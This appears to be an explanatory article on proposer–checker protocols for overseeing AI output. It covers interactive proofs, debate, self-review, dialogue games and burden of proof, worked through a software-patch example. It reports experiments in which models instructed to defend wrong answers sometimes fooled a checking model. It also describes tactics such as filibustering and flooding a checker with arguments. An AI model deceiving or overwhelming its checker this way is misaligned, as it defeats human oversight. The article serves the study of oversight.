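# Structured dialogue protocols for AI systems in which one part proposes and another checks

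## Proposer, checker and the decision to accept a claim

In a proposer–checker system, one party, the proposer, makes a claim and argues for it, while another, the checker, questions the argument and decides whether to accept the claim. In AI systems the proposer is usually a large language model, a program trained to produce text. The checker may be a conventional program, a second language model or a person. A protocol fixes which moves each side may make, what each move does, when the exchange ends and what the verdict is. The idea comes from theoretical computer science in the 1980s, when several researchers asked how a weak but reliable machine could safely use answers from a powerful but untrustworthy one. Language models now produce code, proofs and analyses faster than people can review them, so the question has become practical too.

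### A patch and a few tests

Suppose a warehouse program crashes whenever a customer submits an order with no items, and somebody files an issue (a written report of the fault). A language model reads the issue, writes a patch (a small change to the code) and claims that the patch is safe to merge into the version everybody uses. The claim is true only if the patched program no longer crashes on empty orders and still does everything else it should. The model argues that the crash came from dividing by the number of items, that the patch returns zero before the division happens, and that no other part of the program depends on the old behaviour. The checker has ten minutes to decide whether to accept the claim. The full set of tests takes all night, so the checker can run perhaps five of them, read a little code and ask the model a few questions.

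The first half of the claim is easy to check by submitting an empty order. The second half is harder. *Decided or Open?* (2026), which compares methods of automatic program repair, observes that one failed test is enough to condemn a patch, whereas a patch that passes may still be faulty in ways the tests never exercise. Specialists call a patch "plausible" if it passes all its tests, and many plausible patches are wrong. *SoK* (2026) reviews a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held for systems that repair security flaws automatically. Manual review found mistakes in 20 of 53 patches from one baseline system and 26 of 57 from another, all of which had passed every automatic check. The more accurate competition systems still had 16 to 21% wrong. Some of the bad patches removed the crash but changed what the program did elsewhere, which is the same risk the warehouse checker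 faces.

More testing can expose suspect patches, but it doesn't always settle whether they are correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 plausible patches, of which 68 failed when the auditors ran all the developers' tests. Further tests, which compared each patch with the developers' own fix, flagged 260 patches as suspicious, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed. Reviewers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51.

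Those 51 are good examples of unverifiable claims, which the checker can neither confirm nor refute with the checks and effort available to it. Whether a claim is unverifiable depends on the checker as well as the claim. A reviewer with a week may easily check a claim that a reviewer with ten minutes cannot.

### When checking is easier than producing

Splitting the work makes sense if checking takes less effort than producing. In computation, it takes less because a checker tests one candidate, whereas a producer has to find one among a great many. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can in principle serve as a producer by trying candidates until one passes, so the gap between the two lies in the effort of searching. It is an open question, known as P versus NP, whether that search is ever unavoidable. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap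 from a factual one, which is the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list.

There is some direct evidence that language models show such a gap. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the steps of their own solutions to frontier mathematics problems. They graded a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly, with exceptions on a few problems. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage at checking, since random guessing would grade about half the steps correctly but would not produce any correct steps.

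The warehouse patch shows how the advantage can disappear. The patch is one line long, but confirming that it breaks nothing means ruling out failures on every order anyone might submit. A single bad order is enough to refute the claim, so the checker can reject it much more easily than accept it. The guarantees in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) do not cover claims about how a program behaves on every input. A narrower claim, such as that the patch passes each of 400 listed tests, would be a better candidate, though the maintainer wanted to know more than that.

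Other fields have no exact check. A judge of short stories can pick the better of two drafts, which raises the average quality of the accepted stories but doesn't guarantee that any one of them is good. Sometimes the checker also knows too little. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one language model defend an answer through three to five separate sub-claims while a second accepted, rejected or challenged the weakest of them. Zhang and colleagues later sorted the runs by whether the first answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the checking model (Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5) accepted 101 of 151 right answers without any revision, and only 7 of 47 wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 24 of 96 right answers and 134 of 417 wrong ones, so wrong answers were, if anything, more likely to be accepted. Sedoc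 and colleagues suggest that the checker challenged what it vaguely recognised and accepted what it could not evaluate, though the records don't establish this explanation, only fit it.

### Truth, belief, legibility and acceptance

It is easy to run together four properties that the warehouse example keeps apart.

The claim that the patch is safe may be true, but that depends on what "safe" requires. If the issue doesn't specify whether an empty order should cost nothing or produce an error message, a patch that returns zero may be right or wrong depending on a decision nobody has made yet. This problem is common. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on 55 patches labelled wrong. A later reading of the issues found that only 6 clearly required the behaviour on which the patch had failed, while 32 did not require it. Some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes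 may therefore have been correct acceptances.

The proposer may also believe the claim. "Belief" is a loose word for a language model, and here it means the answer the model's own information supports, whatever it is arguing for. A model that overlooked the monthly sales report, which misreads a zero, can defend the warehouse patch in good faith and be wrong. A model can also defend a claim it doesn't believe. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the correct answers to 198 questions and told it to defend wrong ones. The checking model accepted 12 of these defences. It accepted 18 when the proposer was also told that its checker was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing case, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

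An argument is legible if a weaker checker can reliably tell whether it is right. A model might sincerely and correctly claim that a patch is safe, but support the claim with forty pages on the order in which parallel processes touch shared memory. That argument is useless to somebody with ten minutes to check it. By contrast, "no other function calls this one" is legible even when it is false, because a text search settles it in seconds.

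Acceptance is only the checker's verdict, and the checker can reject a good patch. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

Acceptance is the only one of the four that a protocol controls directly. The aim is to accept true claims and reject false ones. The checker cannot see what the proposer believes, so the decision has to rest mostly on arguments the checker can test.

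### Soundness, completeness and the classical proof

Two guarantees describe how closely acceptance follows truth. Soundness means that the checker rarely or never accepts a false claim, whatever the proposer does. Completeness means that the checker accepts a true claim with high probability when the proposer defends it properly. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects every patch is perfectly sound and one that merges every patch is perfectly complete. The hardware reviewers' low miss rates do not establish soundness, because nobody was choosing faults to fool them.

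The standard definitions go back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989). The proposer has unlimited computing power. The checker can toss coins in secret and ask questions, but it must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Completeness covers only an honest proposer that follows the protocol, while soundness must hold against every possible proposer. The checker therefore need not trust the proposer or know how it works, as long as it can trust its own coin tosses. Rejecting a claim does not show that it is false, because the proposer never had to prove the opposite.

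A well-known example, which Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, use to introduce the subject, concerns graphs: sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. The proposer claims that two graphs are really different, so that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. No general way is known of writing down a short certificate of this. Instead:

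1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. It renames the points at random and sends the result to the proposer.
3. The proposer must name the graph that the checker started from.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough proposer always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy reveals nothing about the coin flip, so any strategy has an even chance of being right. A false claim survives twenty rounds only about once in a million attempts, so a checker that sees twenty correct answers can be nearly certain of something it could not have worked out itself.

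The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the claim has an exact meaning, that the checker carries out every step without error, and that the bound covers every strategy, including ones nobody has thought of. A hurried reviewer who misreads a test log breaks the second assumption. Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes by human checkers, but somebody must then justify a limit on how often those mistakes happen. Sedoc and colleagues use language models in both roles, and they offer no formal guarantees but measure how often accepted answers are right.

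Completeness can fail even with a flawless checker. Shu and colleagues gave AI agents 100 tasks in which the claim was true. The checker was an exact program with at most about a one in eight million chance of accepting a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since superseded, got 62 of the claims accepted on average, including 21 of the 40 that needed several rounds of exchange. In some failed runs, it found the right method but then made mistakes in following the protocol or using its tools. The classical definition of completeness requires only that some sufficiently capable proposer exist, and the model being used may not be capable enough.

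### One proposer, two debaters, or a model reviewing itself

In the warehouse story, a single proposer faces a checker. Researchers call this setup consultancy when the proposer argues for an answer, which may have been assigned to it, and a weaker judge asks it questions. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks between them. If the warehouse used debate, a second model would try to find an order on which the patch fails, and the first would try to show that the supposed failure is harmless.

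According to the comparison in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), the two forms can settle the same range of problems when the players are ideal and there are many rounds. Both reach PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Debate changes who looks for the flaw, because an opponent has every reason to point out awkward evidence that a consultant could steer the judge away from. Zhang and colleagues summarise several experiments in which the consultant had the wrong answer half the time and judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

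In the simplest form, one model proposes and then criticises its own work. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had eleven models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. The same line can mean different things in the two versions. For example, 5/2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. Each model then judged whether its conversion had preserved the program's behaviour, without being told the conversion was its own. The models endorsed 83 of the 262 incorrect conversions of the trickiest programs. Several models caught all their own errors and one caught none. Some correctly explained the change in division but still declared the behaviour unchanged. The programs were ten lines or shorter and many of the models were old, so the rates may not carry over to current systems, though the spread between models is harder to dismiss.

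Sedoc and colleagues also let one model play both parts within a single response. It always accepted its own answer until they required it to raise at least one challenge. Under that rule, 83.9% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 70.3% of the rest. With a separate checker under a similar rule, the figures were 89.9% and 60.9%. This gap is about twice as large, so the separate checker's verdict was a better guide to whether an answer was correct.

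Why self-criticism is weak remains unclear. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a finding that models fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors appear as outside input. If this were the main cause, reviewing in a fresh session should help considerably, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no significant difference between a model reviewing in the original conversation and the same model starting afresh. Adding a different model helped more. One review by each model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different one.

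### Two questions

Anyone who builds a system in which one part proposes and another checks needs to know which rules stop the checker from accepting claims it cannot verify. They also need to know which guarantees still hold when the two parts communicate in ordinary language, where "safe" has no exact definition and the checker can misread a sentence as easily as a test log.

Three bodies of theory are relevant here. Formal dialogue theory treats an exchange as a game with fixed moves and gives each participant a commitment store, a public record of the statements that participant must answer for. Rules on the burden of proof, many of them from law, determine who must support a statement and who loses if that support is missing. Argumentation frameworks record which arguments attack which others and provide a mathematical way to determine which arguments can be accepted.

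## Moves, replies and commitments in a formal dialogue

In *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Prakken divides a formal dialogue game into several parts. The topic language contains the statements under dispute, such as "the patch is safe to merge". The communication language contains the moves a participant can make with a statement, such as claiming, challenging or retracting it. The protocol specifies which moves are legal at each point and whose turn it is, and effect rules specify how each move changes the commitment stores. Further rules determine when the dialogue ends and who has won. Most systems also need a logic to determine whether the reasons given support a statement, and some have a context, which is a set of agreed facts that neither side may dispute. None of these parts specifies how to play well.

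### From fallacies to persuasion

The modern theory began with *Fallacies* (1970) by Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher who also worked on early computing. Hamblin was unhappy with how logic textbooks explained bad arguments. According to teaching notes on the book from McMaster University, formal logic could not account for a fallacy such as begging the question, because a conclusion follows validly from itself. Hamblin instead treated a fallacy as a breach of the rules of the conversation in which the argument is made. He therefore studied dialectical systems, and defined a dialectical system as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues" (quoted in *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'*, 2010).

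In a formal dialogue, a speaker who has to stay consistent may add a statement to the commitment store only if it does not contradict what is already there. *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2009) quotes Hamblin's description of the store as "a kind of persona of beliefs", which need not match the speaker's real ones. A program can therefore have commitments even if nobody has decided whether it has beliefs.

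In 1979 the philosopher J. Mackenzie published an influential system in which, unusually, silence implies consent. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, explains that a claim enters the hearer's store as well as the speaker's, and the hearer can remove it only by challenging it. In the warehouse dispute, a checker that read "no other part of the program depends on the old behaviour" and moved on without challenging it would share the commitment. This default is dangerous for a busy checker, because any claim it had no time to question would count as agreed. Mackenzie also included a "resolve" move, which lets one participant demand that the other sort out a contradiction in its store.

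In 1995, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue. Persuasion is meant to resolve a difference of opinion, negotiation to strike a deal, information seeking to pass on what one side knows, deliberation to choose a course of action, and inquiry to find out something that nobody present knows. The sixth, the quarrel, is a substitute for a fight. The warehouse dispute is persuasion, because the proposer wants its claim accepted. If both sides only wanted to find out whether the patch was safe, it would be an inquiry, and finding a flaw would be a success for both. But the type of a dialogue doesn't show what its participants want. McBurney and Parsons point out that somebody may join a negotiation just to delay a deal.

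Walton and Krabbe's persuasion game splits each speaker's commitment store into assertions, which the speaker has to defend, and concessions, which the speaker has only granted. A checker can therefore concede a point for the sake of argument without having to defend it later.

### Prakken's protocol

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) presents a persuasion protocol that the PERSUASIO platform builds on. In this protocol, every move after the first replies to one earlier move by the other side, either attacking it or surrendering to it. The table lists the protocol's moves, plus "question", which comes from the wider literature.

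| Move | Meaning | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim p | asserts p | why p | concede p | adds p |
| why p | asks for reasons for p | p since q, r | retract p | none |
| p since q, r | gives q and r as reasons for p | why q; why r; a counterargument that defeats this one | concede q, r or p | adds p, q and r |
| concede p | admits p | none | none | adds p |
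| retract p | withdraws p | none | none | removes p |
| question p | asks where the hearer stands on p | not classified: the hearer claims p, claims not-p or declares no commitment | not classified | none |

Prakken's own protocol has no question move, and it rules out a useful kind of questioning by requiring every move to name its target. Suppose a witness says the suspect was at home with the witness on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and only then whether all students are away in the summer. This works because the witness cannot see where the questions lead. A checker that follows the protocol cannot use this technique, because it has to show its target with every move.

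The protocol labels each claim, challenge and argument "in" or "out" to determine who is winning. A move is in if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out, so a move that nobody has answered is in. All other moves are out. The proposer is ahead while its opening claim is in, and otherwise the checker is, so there is a current winner even if the dialogue never formally ends. The checker can concede one premise of an argument and attack another, because conceding a premise does not surrender the whole argument.

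A stricter version adds a relevance rule. An attack is legal only if it changes who is ahead, and a surrender is legal only where an attack on the same point would have changed who is ahead. The turn passes as soon as the speaker gets ahead, so each turn consists of any number of surrenders followed by at most one attack. Two optional rules require participants to keep their own commitments consistent and forbid them from challenging anything those commitments imply.

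### The patch dispute, move by move

The warehouse dispute needs six statements:

- S: the patch is safe to merge.
- F: an empty order no longer crashes the program.
- N: nothing else depends on the old behaviour.
- T: a text search finds no other function that calls this one.
- R: the monthly sales report misreads a zero.
- L: a trial run of the report printed a wrong average.

The table shows the dispute under the stricter version of the protocol. The proposer's moves begin with P and the checker's with C. The stores are shown as they stand at the end of each turn.

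| Turn | Moves | Reply to | Proposer's store | Checker's store | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1: claim S | – | S | empty | proposer |
| 2 | C2: why S | P1 | S | empty | checker |
| 3 | P3: S since F, N | C2 | S, F, N | empty | proposer |
| 4 | C4: concede F; C5: why N | P3 | S, F, N | F | checker |
| 5 | P6: N since T | C5 | S, F, N, T | F | proposer |
| 6 | C7: not-N since R | P6 | S, F, N, T | F, not-N, R | checker |
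| 7 | P8: why R | C7 | S, F, N, T | F, not-N, R | proposer |
| 8 | C9: R since L | P8 | S, F, N, T | F, not-N, R, L | checker |
| 9 | P10: retract N; P11: retract S | C5; C2 | F, T | F, not-N, R, L | checker |

In turn 4 the checker submits an empty order, sees it go through and concedes F. It has no quick test for N, so it asks for reasons. The proposer offers a text search, but the search missed the sales report, which reads saved totals and never calls the function. The checker's counterargument defeats the proposer's argument if the logic ranks it at least as strong.

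C7 puts P6 out, which leaves C5 without an effective answer, so C5 is in and P3 is out. C2 then comes back in, and the opening claim goes out. In turn 9 the proposer gives up N and then S. It has now surrendered to the first challenge and has no legal move left that could change the result, so the dialogue ends.

The proposer is still answerable for F and T. It could open a new dialogue that claims only F, which the checker has already conceded.

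### Dodging a challenge

In the strictest protocols, each turn is a single move, each move gets a single reply, and the reply must address the move just made. After C7, the proposer therefore has to deal with the sales report or give up. The rules also restrict the checker, which in turn 4 would have had to choose between granting F and challenging N unless the protocol allowed a separate reply to each premise. A checker that opened with a weak objection would have used up its only reply to that move.

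Prakken shows that a limit of one reply can even exclude an objection that nobody could have made in time. Suppose P3 had included the premise that the patch saves a total of zero, and the checker had used its only reply to ask about something else. The proposer then answers that the sales report averages all saved totals. Together, the two premises imply that the report will change. The checker now has a decisive objection to P3 but cannot make it, because it has no replies left.

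If a move may have several replies, the proposer can go back to an earlier move and try a different argument. After turn 8, it might return to C2 and argue that the patch is safe because the company is about to retire the sales report. The old objection stays open and still defeats the first argument, so the proposer benefits only if the new argument holds up on its own. Either way, the checker has to examine the new argument, and perhaps another after that, within the same ten minutes. This gives an advantage to a proposer that can write arguments faster than the checker can read them.

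A time limit makes the problem worse. The proposer in the table is ahead after turns 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the ten minutes had run out after turn 7, it would have been the current winner because it had just asked "why?". A claim that the checker never challenged is "in" for the same reason. Whether the last speaker should benefit like this depends on the burden of proof, which determines who loses when a challenge goes unanswered.

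A participant sometimes has a good reason to postpone a reply. In Prakken's running example, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag, and Olga cites newspaper reports of airbags that expand without cause. Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Instead of defending newspapers, Olga objects that the car has a very high top speed. If Paul cannot answer that objection, his claim fails whether or not newspapers are reliable.

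Walton and Krabbe's game forbids Olga's manoeuvre by requiring each turn to reply to everything in the previous turn except concessions and retractions. The reply must address every premise of an argument, as well as the unstated assumption that the premises support the conclusion. This ensures that no challenge goes unanswered, but if a proposer submits an argument with forty premises, the checker must concede or challenge all forty at once. A checker that can't honestly do either will probably concede some of them anyway.

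Prakken's relevance rule lets participants postpone replies and return to old moves, but they cannot pursue a line of argument that the other side has abandoned. A weaker form of the rule lets a speaker continue after getting ahead, so the checker could raise three objections in one turn and the proposer would have to answer them all. Both forms depend only on the structure of the exchange, so an argument such as "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could count as relevant.

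A participant can also escape a difficult position by retracting a commitment. In Hamblin's main game both sides could retract their commitments endlessly, which made it hard to build a case on anything the other side had granted. Prakken allows a retraction only in reply to a challenge. Challenges can also be abused. The proposer could have met the trial run with "why L?" and then demanded reasons for the reasons given. Prakken's review calls this filibustering and suggests two remedies. One is a context, which here might contain test logs that both sides must accept. The other is a third party who can require the challenger to argue against the statement. People often avoid such tactics out of courtesy, but Prakken warns that self-interested software will explore every possibility to avoid losing.

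### A sceptic and an opponent

Only a participant who wants to win has a reason to filibuster. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes analyses proof as a dialogue in which the checker has an aim other than winning. A prover tries to lead a sceptic, step by step, from premises the sceptic has granted to a conclusion. The sceptic asks "why?" when a step is unclear and looks for counterexamples, cases in which the premises hold but the conclusion fails. A proof succeeds if the sceptic can follow every step and find no counterexample. On this view, a written proof is the prover's half of the dialogue, with answers to the sceptic's likely questions included.

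The prover and the sceptic compete over individual steps but cooperate to produce a good proof. Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, adopts a version in which the sceptic does not mind how the dialogue ends but insists that the position be coherent. By contrast, an opponent who wants to win benefits whenever the claim fails, even if the claim is true.

In the patch dispute, the difference shows in C4, where the checker conceded F. This brought the checker no closer to winning, and an opponent would probably not have done it. A sceptic concedes F because the empty order went through. The maintainer then learns that half the claim has survived, which is useful for deciding what to repair. But an opponent has more reason than a sceptic to keep searching until it finds something like the sales report. Both have the same moves and stores, so the protocol alone does not determine whether the checker will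 be a sceptic or an opponent.

### Elenchus: a record of accepted tensions

Elenchus, the system that Allen's paper of March 2026 describes, gives the sceptic's part to a language model. A person sets out a position on some topic, and the model looks for places where it does not hold together. The person has the last word, so the model does only half of a checker's job: it questions but does not decide. Allen defines the system as follows:

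- A position [C : D] consists of a set C of commitments, which the person asserts, and a set D of denials.
- A tension is a claim that nobody can coherently assert certain commitments, Γ, while denying certain other statements, Δ. Γ comes from C and Δ from D.
- The person accepts a tension by retracting something in Γ or Δ, and contests it by rejecting the claim that they clash.
- Every accepted tension enters a set I of material implications, each of which records that Γ and the denial of Δ do not go together.
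- The full state is ⟨[C : D], T, I⟩, where T contains the tensions still open.

Suppose the warehouse maintainer asserts "an empty order costs nothing" and denies "the monthly average will change". The model proposes a tension between the two. If the maintainer agrees and withdraws the denial, the record gains an implication from the first statement to the second. If the maintainer contests the tension, the model drops it and nothing is added to I.

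A 786-line prompt defines the model's role and instructs it to read each claim in its strongest plausible form before challenging it, and to keep challenges open until the person resolves them. The model files every commitment, denial and tension as a separate entry on GitHub, so anyone with access can trace an implication back to the exchange that produced it.

Allen reports one case study, on PROV-O, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for recording where data came from. A co-editor of the standards family gave the model 350 words of the specification. The model extracted ten commitments from them and then raised seven challenges. The session ended with 19 commitments, no denials, no open tensions and nine implications. The co-editor also retracted one commitment, about whether a single relation could identify the same thing across different contexts. Six of the seven challenges matched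 design problems that a later study had reconstructed from the standard's history, including 8,820 emails and 152 teleconferences. This is good coverage for one session on a short text. But the co-editor already knew these problems, so the case cannot show that the method finds new ones, as Allen acknowledges. The case study also has no second expert or rival method for comparison.

The record also differs somewhat from the definitions. A tension is defined as a conflict between commitments and denials, whereas each of the nine implications links an earlier commitment to one the expert added when answering a challenge. Such an implication can be read to mean that asserting the first commitment and denying the second would be incoherent, but the case study does not report that the expert ever denied the second.

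The system protects better against false tensions the model proposes than against real ones it misses. The person can contest a false tension and loses only a little time. Allen notes that neither side may ever notice a missed one, because nothing prompts the person to think about it and the model cannot report what it did not detect. Nineteen commitments form 171 pairs and 969 triples, any of which might conflict, so nobody is likely to check them all by hand. The person can also contest a real tension by mistake, and the protocol has no further test to catch the error.

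Apart from the trivial case in which somebody asserts and denies the same statement, the record contains only the implications that the expert accepted. If it shows no implication between two answers, they may be independent, or the expert may not have been asked about a link. Allen tested 34 pairs of answers to different challenges, found that no answer implied another, and took this as confirmation that the challenges had addressed separate design problems. But the test could not have found an implication between answers that nobody had linked.

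### What commitment rules can enforce

Commitment rules can keep a participant consistent, at least to the extent that someone checks for contradictions. Under Prakken's consistency rule, a proposer that has claimed N cannot also claim not-N. Mackenzie's resolve move relies on the other participant to object, and it covers only immediate consequences. Given "p", "if p then q" and "if q then r", q is an immediate consequence but r is not. This limit is realistic for participants with little time, but a contradiction that takes several steps to derive can go unnoticed in a commitment store.

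The rules also make a participant answerable for its statements. When the checker challenges N, the proposer has to support it, withdraw it or fall behind. It cannot later claim to have said only that it had found no other dependency. A definite list of statements to question considerably helps a checker reading pages of fluent text.

A participant can answer every challenge without contradicting themselves and still be insincere. Prakken's example is an accused person who pleads innocent while knowing they are guilty. The models that Zhang and colleagues instructed to defend wrong answers could also have answered every challenge consistently.

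Some researchers have tried to write sincerity into the rules. In a protocol by Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud, which Prakken reviews, each participant has a private set of beliefs and may claim only what it can argue for from those beliefs and the other side's commitments. A "thoughtful" participant needs an argument that survives the counterarguments the participant itself can construct. The public record does not contain the participants' beliefs, so nobody can tell from it whether they have obeyed these rules. A designer who builds both sides can program them to comply, but one who builds only the checker cannot be sure that somebody else's model does.

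The same protocol has a flaw that matters for claims a checker cannot verify. Suppose the proposer believes N and believes that N makes the patch safe, while the checker believes N is false. The proposer claims that the patch is safe, and this claim becomes one of its commitments. The checker must reason from its own beliefs plus the proposer's commitments, so the claim itself gives it an argument that the patch is safe. It has no argument that the patch is unsafe, only an objection to N, which the proposer has not yet mentioned, so the rules oblige it to concede. Prakken suggests making participants reason only from their own beliefs and commitments, or having them consider how reliable the source is.

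Commitment rules do not guarantee truth. Prakken proves that the proposer is ahead exactly when its claim is justified, under the logic, by the premises that remain defended. This holds if the dialogue is finite, nobody has surrendered, and both sides have made every counterargument that the statements in the dialogue allow. Prakken calls one direction of this result soundness, but it is a much weaker guarantee than the soundness of an interactive proof because it concerns only what follows from the premises. A premise counts as defended if nobody has challenged it, so a false statement that the checker never questions can support a winning argument. Even a false statement that the checker questions may survive if the proposer replies with another statement that the checker cannot test.

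## Burden of proof and the default verdict

Commitment rules record what each side must answer for, but they do not determine the verdict if time runs out before a point is settled. Courts often face this situation and handle it by assigning the burden of proof. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) notes that scholars disagree about how far legal methods suit ordinary argument. However, a checker with ten minutes to accept or reject a patch is in much the same position as a judge.

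### Three burdens

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for at least three different things. Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, define each by a question about a disputed statement P:

- Burden of production: who loses on P if nobody provides any evidence for it?
- Burden of persuasion: who loses on P in the end if the evidence is balanced?
- Tactical burden: who would probably lose on P if the exchange stopped now?

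The law assigns the burdens of production and persuasion, while the tactical burden depends on how the argument is going. In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (2009), Prakken and Sartor argue that only the tactical burden can move between the parties. A party meets the burden of production once, by offering evidence on which reasonable people could disagree, after which it no longer applies. The burden of persuasion stays with the same party until the end of the case. Prakken and Sartor argue that writers who describe the burden of production as shifting have confused it with the tactical burden.

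Suppose the maintainer in the warehouse dispute makes the proposer responsible for showing both F, that an empty order no longer crashes the program, and N, that nothing else depends on the old behaviour. The proposer has the burden of persuasion for both throughout the dialogue. Its text search in turn 5 is some evidence for N, so it meets the burden of production, which does not pass to the checker. The tactical burden lies with whoever is behind, so it switches sides with every turn up to the eighth. For example, the checker has it after the text search, and the proposer has it again once the checker brings up the sales report.

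Because the proposer has the burden of persuasion, it no longer wins automatically if time runs out after turn 7. The maintainer has to decide whether the proposer's arguments establish N to the required degree. A text search that covers only direct calls may well not be enough, whoever spoke last.

With the sales report, it is harder to decide who must prove that a particular fault does or does not exist. Legal systems assign this burden differently in different kinds of case. In a murder trial, the prosecution must produce evidence of a killing and of intent, but it need not anticipate every possible defence. An accused who claims self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that the accused did not act in self-defence. In a contract dispute, a defendant who claims to have been insane when accepting the offer must both produce evidence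 and persuade the court, so the contract stands if the evidence of insanity is balanced.

A maintainer could apply either rule to a patch. Under the murder trial's rule, the checker's test run of the report is enough to require the proposer to show that the report still works. Under the contract dispute's rule, the checker must prove the fault, which may take much longer than ten minutes.

A checker can also lose its advantage by trying to prove the patch unsafe, when it only had to insist that the proposer had not yet shown the patch to be safe. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, recalls a warning by the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately about an army that made the same mistake when it left a fort it could have held, fought in the open, and lost.

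### Standards of proof

A burden of persuasion means little until somebody decides how much persuasion is enough. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, present a computer model, named after an ancient Greek sceptic, that works out which statements are acceptable given the arguments made so far. An argument is defensible in this model if all its premises hold. Each statement has its own proof standard, and the model defines three, from weakest to strongest:

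- Scintilla of evidence: there is at least one defensible argument for the statement.
- Best argument: some defensible argument for the statement has priority over every defensible argument against it.
- Dialectical validity: there is at least one defensible argument for the statement and none against it.

A scintilla is so little that a statement and its opposite can both meet the standard. Under the two stronger standards that cannot happen.

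Gordon and colleagues use a murder case to show how the standard of proof can decide the verdict. One witness testifies that the victim attacked the accused with a knife. Another testifies that the accused had time to run away. Neither argument has priority over the other. In a civil case about the same killing, the accused has to prove self-defence with an argument that has priority, so the defence fails. In a criminal trial, self-defence stands unless the argument against it has priority, so the defence succeeds. The example resembles the case of O.J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder and then lost a civil case over the same killings.

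A later version, Gordon and Walton's *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, replaces the priority ordering with numerical weights. An audience, such as a jury, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. The two highest standards also use thresholds, called α, β and γ, which the rules of each dialogue must set.

Suppose the maintainer is the audience and the dispute is at an early stage. The text search supports N with a weight of 0.7. The only argument against N is an old comment in the sales report's code, which mentions saved totals and has a weight of 0.4. Let α be 0.6, β be 0.2 and γ be 0.3.

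| Standard | Test | Verdict on N |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | at least one applicable argument for N | met |
| Preponderance of the evidence | strongest argument for N outweighs the strongest against | met, 0.7 to 0.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | in addition, the strongest argument for N exceeds α and its lead exceeds β | met, with 0.7 above 0.6 and a lead of 0.3 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | in addition, the strongest argument against N is below γ | not met, since 0.4 is above 0.3 |

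The maintainer would accept N under the first three standards and reject it under the last. If the comment were more explicit and had a weight of 0.55, the lead would shrink to 0.15 and N would also fail the test for clear and convincing evidence.

Gordon and Walton do not treat these weights as probabilities, because that would require statistics that people arguing about a single case rarely have. A weight of 0.7 therefore does not mean that such claims are true 70% of the time, and even the highest standard of proof does not limit how often false claims meet it.

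The model also counts only the strongest argument on each side, because arguments are rarely independent and adding them up would exaggerate their force. This is useful against a proposer that can write faster than the checker can read, since forty arguments with a weight of 0.5 count no more than one argument with that weight. Agreement can even weaken a case, as in an example Gordon and Walton borrow from Prakken, where two witnesses belong to a group whose members are more likely to back each other up when a statement is false than when it is true. Two reviews by copies of one language model could have a similar problem if the copies tend to miss the same errors.

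High standards of proof can also work against the checker. Suppose it objects that the patch is unsafe because the sales report reads saved totals, and the arguments for and against that premise are equally strong. Under the best-argument standard, the premise fails, and Carneades then disregards the whole objection, although it may be true. Some logicians think an argument in this state should still be able to interfere with other arguments. Gordon and colleagues reply that whoever chose the standard placed a burden on the objector, who did not meet it. A maintainer who wants unresolved doubts to count should therefore hold the checker's objections to a lower standard than the proposer's claims.

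### Critical questions

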